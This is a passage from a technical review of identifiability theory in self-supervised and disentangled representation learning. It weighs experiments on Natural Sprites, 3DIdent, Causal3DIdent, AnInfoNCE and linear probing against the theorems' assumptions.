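SlowVAE has no advantage on Natural Sprites, partly because of the score used. MCC averages correlations over five factors, including shape, which has no natural order, and orientation, which returns to its starting point after a full turn. A correlation can be low for such factors even if the representation separates their values well. For one SlowVAE model that Klindt and colleagues plotted, the five correlations were 74, 96, 88, 2 and 27, which average to 57. The three high values are presumably those of position and size. Klindt and colleagues also kept shape and orientation fixed within every pair, so their theorem, which needs every factor to change, does not cover this data set.

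Natural Sprites allowed a test of the independence assumption. The theorem assumes that factors change separately, but in real video, position and size tend to change together. Klindt and colleagues removed this dependence by combining, for example, the horizontal movement from one clip with the vertical movement from another. MCC rose from 49.1 to 52.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a version of the data with discrete factor values, MCC fell from 52.6 to 49.9. This dependence does not seem to be what limits SlowVAE's performance.

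In the introduction to his thesis, Sharma gives a higher figure, 90.6% for disentangling position and scale. This matches the MCC above a plot of a single SlowVAE model trained on KITTI Masks, but the plot's caption doesn't give the time gap. The average over ten seeds at 0.15 seconds, 79.6, is a better guide to the method's performance. The same plot also shows a score of 74.8 for a β-VAE, a standard model that learns from single images without information about time, so much of the 90.6 may come from how easy it is to find three factors of a silhouette.

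### Rendered teapots

To test the contrastive theory on images with colour, lighting and depth, which silhouettes lack, Zimmermann and colleagues built 3DIdent, a data set of 250,000 rendered pictures of a teapot under a coloured spotlight. Ten factors determine each picture: three for the teapot's position, three for its rotation, and one each for the teapot's hue, the ground's hue, the spotlight's position and the spotlight's hue. To make a positive pair, they took one picture, drew a set of factors close to its own, and paired it with the existing picture whose factors were nearest to those drawn. The pairs therefore follow the intended distribution only approximately.

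They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and tested it on 25,000 pictures that it had not seen.

| Source of pairs | Representation and loss | R² (%) | MCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian changes | Box, Gaussian | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Laplace changes | Box, Gaussian | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian changes | Unbounded, Gaussian | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Gaussian changes | Sphere, von Mises-Fisher | 65.7 | 42.4 |
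| Image augmentations | Sphere, von Mises-Fisher | 45.5 | 46.3 |

The first three rows show the same pattern as the simulations. (MCC can be higher than R² because R² corresponds to a squared correlation, and 0.983 squared is about 0.966.) A network trained with labels reached an R² of 98.7% and an MCC of 99.3%, so training without labels lowers the scores only slightly.

The last two rows are closer to common practice, in which an encoder scales its outputs to length 1. This forces ten factors that fill a box onto a sphere, and R² falls by about 31 points. Replacing the controlled changes with the usual crops and colour distortions lowers R² by another 20 points. MCC is already so low on the sphere that the augmentations make no clear difference to it. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the drop in R² to a mismatch between the pairs that augmentation produces and those that the loss assumes.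 The theory of content and style predicts, more specifically, that the factors altered by the augmentations should be the ones that disappear.

### What augmentations remove

The tests in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* also began with a simulation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drew five content and five style factors, mixed them with a random network, and trained an encoder on pairs with identical content. They then predicted the factors from the representation with a flexible nonlinear regression, because the theorem guarantees recovery of the content only up to an invertible function.

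| Style factor changes with probability | Factors correlated within content and within style | Style depends on content | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No | No | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | No | No | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The network recovers content almost perfectly in every case. Much of the rise in the style score need not indicate a failure. In the last row, each style factor is partly a linear function of the content, so a regression can predict style from a representation that contains only content.

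This explanation doesn't work for the 0.37, because content and style are still independent in that row. A representation of content alone would score about zero, so the representation must also encode some style. This may be due to spare capacity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an encoder with more outputs than there are content factors uses the extra outputs to encode style, since this increases entropy. Correlated content factors might leave similar spare capacity in an encoder of the right size, at least when training doesn't reach the optimum.

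For images, Sharma and von Kügelgen extended 3DIdent to Causal3DIdent, which has seven classes of object, including the teapot, a hare, a dragon and a cow. The object's hue, position and rotation depend causally on other factors; hares, for example, tend to have colours similar to their surroundings. Class, background hue and the spotlight's position and hue are drawn independently. The encoder had eight outputs and was trained with the loss from SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method.

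They made pairs either by augmenting the images or by changing chosen factors directly and rendering the scene again. The theorem describes the second method. In the table, the class column shows how well a linear classifier recovers the class, and the other columns give R² for a nonlinear regression.

| How pairs differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
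|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Positions and hues re-rendered | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

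No augmentation changes the object's class, so class should always be part of the content. With small crops alone, however, the score is 0.14, about chance level for seven classes. The network had learned the background hue and almost nothing else. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the network can match the pairs using one easily computed property that every crop shares. Colour distortion removes this shortcut and makes class recoverable. They note that SimCLR's results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also depend on combining crops with colour distortion.

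They reason from the separate results that colour distortion removes the hues and crops remove position and rotation, and conclude that combining the two isolates class as the "sole content variable". The table supports this for the hues. The background hue is gone. Object hue still scores 0.28 to 0.30, but its score is at least as high after re-rendering with new hues, so the dependence of hue on other factors can explain what remains.

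The results do not support the claim for position and rotation. With large crops and colour distortion, the scores are still 0.59 for the object's position and 0.74 for its rotation. Class could account for some of this, because these factors depend on it, but the spotlight's position does not. If class were the only content, the spotlight's score would be near zero, but it is 0.59 with large crops and 0.93 with small ones, compared with 0.07 when the positions actually change. This is probably because a crop moves the object within the frame but preserves its shading, which shows where the light is. The step from separate to combined augmentations is also doubtful, because a network that relies on background hue may ignore position even if crops have not destroyed it.

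The last row fits the theorem poorly in another way. Only positions and hues change there, so rotation is content and the encoder should keep it, but the score for rotation is 0.34. Even when the pairs are made as the theory prescribes, a trained network may keep only the content that is easiest to use.

The remaining style information matters more when users take the representation from an earlier layer. They usually do, because the last few layers are often added only for the loss and discarded after training. Sharma reports in the thesis that, for augmentations used in practice, a linear regression recovers the object's position with an R² of 0.35 from the output layer and 0.71 from an intermediate layer. The theorem covers only the outputs that enter the loss, so it gives no reason to expect that earlier layers also lose style information such as position.

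### Objects and causal graphs

Tests of object representations also need known factors because, as Sharma points out, a model can divide an image into regions that match the objects without storing each object in its own slot. Brady and colleagues therefore compared slots with the true factors of each object. They experimented first on synthetic scenes and then with existing object-centric models, and found that recovery of the slots correlated closely with how well a model satisfied the two properties their theorem requires, a compositional decoder and an invertible encoder. So the theorem is useful for predicting which models will succeed, even though none of the existing models was designed to satisfy it.

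Reizinger and colleagues tested their Jacobian method on synthetic data sets for which they knew the causal graph. The method recovered the graphs for several data sets and did better than earlier methods in most, but not all, settings. Because they chose the equations and the noise themselves, these tests give little evidence of how well it would work on measured quantities such as altitude and temperature, where hidden common causes are hard to exclude.

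Most of the tests above have the same limit. They show that recovery can still work when factors are dependent, when the distribution of changes is wrong, or when pairs are sampled only approximately correctly, and they identify some of the conditions under which it fails. They cannot show whether recovery would work on natural images, because the experimenters chose the factors and, except in the two benchmarks built from video, how those factors changed.

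## Evidence from natural video and working models

Klindt and colleagues checked one of the group's assumptions directly on natural video. They collected more than 300,000 transitions of object masks, the outlines of objects in successive frames. The masks came from YouTube-VOS, a collection of YouTube clips, and KITTI-MOTS, a collection of street scenes. For each transition, they measured the change in the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area, then fitted generalized Laplace distributions to these changes.

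All three kinds of change were sparse. Sharma reports that the exponent $\alpha$ was below 1 for the factors studied, so the changes were sparser than under a Laplace distribution. These exponents are well within the range that the SlowVAE theorem allows, but the theory behind PCL requires $\alpha$ above 1, so its guarantee does not cover such changes. The SlowVAE model isn't an exact match either, because it fixes $\alpha$ at 1.

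The same measurements contradict the assumption that factors change independently, since an object that moves towards the camera usually shifts in the frame and grows at the same time. The tests on Natural Sprites suggest that this matters little in practice. A more serious limit is that masks give only position and size, so nobody measured how rotation, colour or lighting change in these videos. Even mask area isn't quite a factor of the scene, since it depends on the object's size, its distance from the camera and whatever stands in front of it. The group also tested its models only on silhouettes and rendered shapes, not on the videos themselves.

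### Sharma's assessment and proposals

Sharma writes in the last chapter of the thesis that disentangled representation learning "still hasn't achieved real-world impact in practice". By 2024 researchers had proposed many assumptions that make factors identifiable, but hardly anyone had checked them on real data. Checking them requires annotating the data with the factors' values, which learning without labels was meant to avoid. Recent models could annotate images automatically, but Sharma notes that if disentanglement works only for properties these models already recognise, its practical use is unclear.

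Sharma mainly proposes starting with data that people have already annotated and looking for structure there. ImageNet-X adds human annotations of factors such as brightness to the ImageNet validation set and to some of the training images. None of these factors is continuous, but a researcher could still find out which depend on one another, or how they relate to the pixels, and then choose a theorem whose assumptions fit. Sharma also considers making positive pairs with an image generator that keeps one chosen factor fixed. He finds this less satisfying because the same generator could instead produce labelled data for supervised training.

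He has planning in mind as an application, and again uses driving as the example. A planner could follow explicit steps: if there is a stop sign or a person ahead, brake early enough to stop well before contact, wait, check that the path is clear, and drive on. Such rules need symbols, meaning variables for what is there and where, and a disentangled representation could supply them without labelling.

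Sharma raises two objections to this in the thesis: the rules are rigid, and there may be too many situations to write rules for. Sharma replies that random behaviour is unacceptable where safety is at stake, and that the number of rules depends on how finely one spells out the reasoning. This defends rules in general but doesn't show that the symbols should come from disentanglement rather than from a detector trained with labels, which are not hard to get for stop signs and pedestrians. The components of a disentangled representation are also unnamed, because the theorems don't determine their order, so someone would still have to find out which one tracks the distance to a pedestrian.

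### Real augmentations

The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues assumes that all factors change equally within a pair, while the theorem on content and style assumes that some never change. Real augmentations fit neither description well. A strong crop changes some factors drastically, blurring changes sharpness moderately, and the object's class usually survives both. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, therefore give each factor its own weight:

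$$p(\tilde{z} \mid z) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \Lambda_i (\tilde{z}_i - z_i)^2\Big).$$

A factor with a large $\Lambda_i$ stays close to its old value, and one with a small $\Lambda_i$ can change a lot. Equal weights on a sphere give the von Mises-Fisher distribution, and a mixture of very large and small weights approximates the split between content and style. Their loss, AnInfoNCE, compares representations with the same kind of weighted distance and learns the weights during training. At its optimum, $h$ is an orthogonal map that can mix only factors with equal weights.

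In simulations with two groups of factors, ordinary InfoNCE recovered almost none of the more changeable group (R² near 0), while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups. The results on images were mixed. The last two columns of the table show how much information besides class the representation retains. For the two photo collections, they give a linear classifier's average accuracy at detecting the augmentations (chance is 50%). For Causal3DIdent, they give the R² of a nonlinear regression on the true factors.

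| Data | Source of pairs | Class, InfoNCE | Class, AnInfoNCE | Other information, InfoNCE | Other information, AnInfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentations | 90.9% | 88.4% | 57.7% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | Augmentations | 68.2% | 59.0% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Causal3DIdent | Augmentations | 100% | 84% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Causal3DIdent | Factors changed directly | 100% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.94 |

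When the pairs follow the assumed distribution, AnInfoNCE recovers far more information without losing any. With augmentations, it recovers somewhat more but loses information about class, so unequal changes explain only part of the mismatch. Rusak and colleagues also mapped augmented images of handwritten digits back to the factors of a generative model. They found that the partners' factors did not follow a Gaussian distribution and sometimes formed two separate clusters. Using a single augmentation removed the trade-off on Causal3DIdent, but this does not work well for photographs, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 48.6% when colour changes were the only augmentation.

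Lower class accuracy is not necessarily a defect. In *Position*, their call for a more empirical identifiability theory, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) point out that ImageNet classification tests only the information that classification needs. Capturing orientation as well does not raise a representation's score. But AnInfoNCE is still not a solution, since even on Causal3DIdent it recovers the factors only partly when the pairs come from augmentations.

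The mismatch is worst when some factor never changes. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, prove that the correct representation then does not minimize InfoNCE. If a representation has recovered the sphere of factors exactly, shrinking the changing factors slightly relative to the fixed ones and rescaling the result to length 1 brings the two members of a pair closer together, because they already agree on the fixed factors. For a small enough distortion, the reduction in overall spread is negligible by comparison, so InfoNCE falls below its value for any rotation or reflection of the true factors.

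They also tested this on a sphere in three dimensions with five mixing functions. R² was at least 0.99 when every coordinate could change. Fixing one coordinate within pairs lowered R² to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the functions, and to 0.72 for the fifth, with large differences between runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem on content and style, which doesn't guarantee anything about a linear regression.

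### Finite data, imperfect training and architecture

In the position paper, Reizinger and colleagues list what theorems about perfectly trained models leave out: data set size, batch size, initial weights, training speed, and the common practice of discarding the last layers. They also note that two models with almost the same loss can differ qualitatively, so being close to the optimum may not be enough.

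Even data that satisfy the assumptions provide evidence for this concern. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 1,000 simulated observations for which their theorem guarantees linear recovery. R² was 99.8% with five factors, 97.2% with ten and 82.1% with twenty, which is not many for a photograph. With five factors, it was only 65.5% when the observations of each class lay very close together. Training time also matters. Rusak and colleagues saw networks learn the content first and the style later, so stopping early can look like a failure of identifiability.

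The position paper proposes a research programme to develop a theory that would cover the whole training process and start from measured properties of data. It cites the video measurements of Klindt and colleagues as an example of matching a model to reality. Finite-sample analyses of nonlinear ICA have begun to appear, but in 2025 Reizinger and colleagues still described them as almost entirely missing. They also discuss the opposing view that progress comes from more data and computing power, regardless of theory. They reply that adding data can make a model seem to generalise better merely because the training set now includes the test cases. They add that scientists who use these methods, for example in neuroscience or climate research, need the correct factors as well as good predictions.

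A related criticism concerns the network itself. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, give an example in which the loss says nothing about usefulness. Each input is a list of numbers, all 1 or −1, and its label depends on the first few. An augmentation multiplies the remaining numbers by a random value between 0 and 1. One representation reaches the lowest possible loss and allows perfect classification. Another reaches exactly the same loss and does no better than guessing. Trained networks fell in between, and not in the order of their losses:

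| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible loss, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Best possible loss, useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Multilayer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Multilayer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear map has the worst loss but the best accuracy of the trained models. The useless solution is possible because shrinking a number never changes its sign, so every augmented copy can still be matched to its original. The linear map is too simple to exploit this.

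Saunshi and colleagues directly target a different body of theory, which derives bounds on classification accuracy from the contrastive loss, and mention the Tübingen papers only as related work. In the terms of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the signs that never change are content. Their theorem guarantees recovery of the content only up to an invertible function, which does not ensure that a linear classifier can predict the label. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it shows that block-identifiability may be of little help to someone who wants to use the representation.

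Later theoretical work takes the network's architecture into account. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Zaliaduonis and colleagues found that a suitable encoder can make up for missing variation. With one coordinate fixed, encoders designed to invert the particular mixing function raised R² to between 0.88 and 1.00. But these encoders already contained most of the solution, and nobody knows the mixing function for photographs. Among ordinary architectures tested on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network beat a vision transformer, which beat a plain multilayer network, and the gap between the first and the last widened when the augmentations did not include cropping. This fits the argument, but the experiment measured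 class accuracy, so it isn't evidence about whether the networks recovered the factors.

### New combinations and object slots

Experiments have cast doubt on a common reason for wanting disentanglement, which is that a model that represents position and hue separately should be able to handle a red object on the left even if it has only seen red objects on the right. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) start from evidence that generative models with highly disentangled representations fail on combinations of factors missing from training. They ask whether the encoder misplaces the new combinations or a later step goes wrong.

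The identifiability theorems describe $h$ only on the data that the model has learned to fit, so they don't predict success on combinations that never occur in those data. The failures therefore don't contradict the proofs, but they weaken one of the main reasons for wanting identifiability. Montero and colleagues also suggested that the models may have failed because they separated the factors but did not divide the image into its parts. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) takes up this possibility.

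Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, prove that autoencoders handle new combinations of known objects if the decoder has a suitable structure and training keeps the encoder consistent with the decoder. An additive decoder, for example, draws each object's slot separately and sums the results, so once it can draw a cup and a ball, it can draw them together without having seen the pair. The consistency training is needed because the encoder may still misread a new scene that the decoder draws correctly. The paper shows that such generalization is possible under known conditions, but its tests used synthetic images and so do not yet provide evidence about photographs.

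Models that already segment real video well without labels pose another challenge to object slots. Good masks give position and size directly, but they do not guarantee a separate slot for each object. Sharma notes that they would if the decoder were additive. Practical decoders normalise their masks across all slots, which breaks additivity. The difference between good masks and separate slots matters only to users who need more than the mask, such as an object's rotation or its colour apart from the lighting.

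The success of these segmentation models is also hard to explain with the theory of content and style. Many of them use features from DINO, a network trained to match augmented copies of images, and the theory implies that this training should discard position. Sharma suggests two explanations. The first is that DINO's training includes many small crops, which may leave no factor unchanged and so remove the shortcuts. The second is that the theorem covers only the output that enters the loss, while segmentation models use the features of individual image patches. The second explanation is consistent with the group's finding that intermediate layers retain more information about position. The first is more doubtful, because Causal3DIdent networks trained with small crops alone retained little except the background hue.

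### Linear representations in large models

Researchers often find that a linear classifier, called a probe, can detect a concept from a language model's internal activity, such as whether a text is in French. Differences between representations can also be roughly parallel, as in word embeddings, where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such findings. Sharma considers it a practical but weaker counterpart of linear identifiability, because it involves a separate map for each chosen concept rather than a single linear map that recovers all the factors.

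If every factor had its own exact linear readout, stacking the readouts into one matrix would give the single map that recovers them all. But probes cover only the concepts that someone thought to test, and usually only yes-or-no versions of them. Suppose one component of a representation equals $z_1^3$, where $z_1$ is horizontal position. A linear classifier can separate left from right without error, although no linear function of that component recovers the position itself. A probe can therefore succeed even if the representation distorts the factor being probed and has lost others entirely.

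The cross-entropy paper offers a reason why linear representations might arise. Reizinger and colleagues assume that each class $c$ has a vector $v_c$ on a sphere and that the factors of its members follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution around it. The classifier multiplies the representation $f(x)$ by a weight vector $w_c$ for each class. If the classes are equally common, a perfect classifier must satisfy

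$$\beta\,(w_c - w_{c'})^\top f(x) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'})^\top z$$

for every pair of classes, where $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are constants. Both sides are logarithms of the odds between the two classes. With enough classes, spread out in all directions, these equations force $f(x)$ to be a linear function of $z$. Labels for a quite different purpose can thus be enough to recover the factors up to a linear map.

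The theorem doesn't explain all of the experimental results. A linear readout recovered position from networks trained only to classify the shape in dSprites images, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. But dSprites has three shapes, which give at most two independent equations of this kind, too few to determine scale and both coordinates. Something else must have preserved position, and the raw pixels already gave a correlation of 0.92.

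For photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, the annotated dataset that Sharma recommends. Linear classifiers could predict most of its factors from two standard ImageNet networks significantly better than chance. Some factors, such as brightness, could also be predicted from untrained networks or from the pixels. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated factors are probably not the true ones, so the results are evidence that concepts can be predicted from the networks, but they support identifiability only indirectly.

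Two models can also agree without having recovered the true factors. Under some conditions, two networks trained to discriminate between examples provably learn the same representation up to a linear map, but both could still distort the true factors in the same way.

A stricter test is to change the representation and observe the output. Sharma describes work from 2023 that steered an image generator by altering only the part of its representation that corresponded to a chosen concept, and that outperformed an earlier method for combining concepts. Such an experiment shows that the altered part affects the output, which a probe alone cannot establish, but it does not show that this part matches a cause of the data. For example, a unit that responds only to bright pictures has one clear meaning, but it does not distinguish between brightness caused by a strong lamp, a white wall or a long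 exposure.
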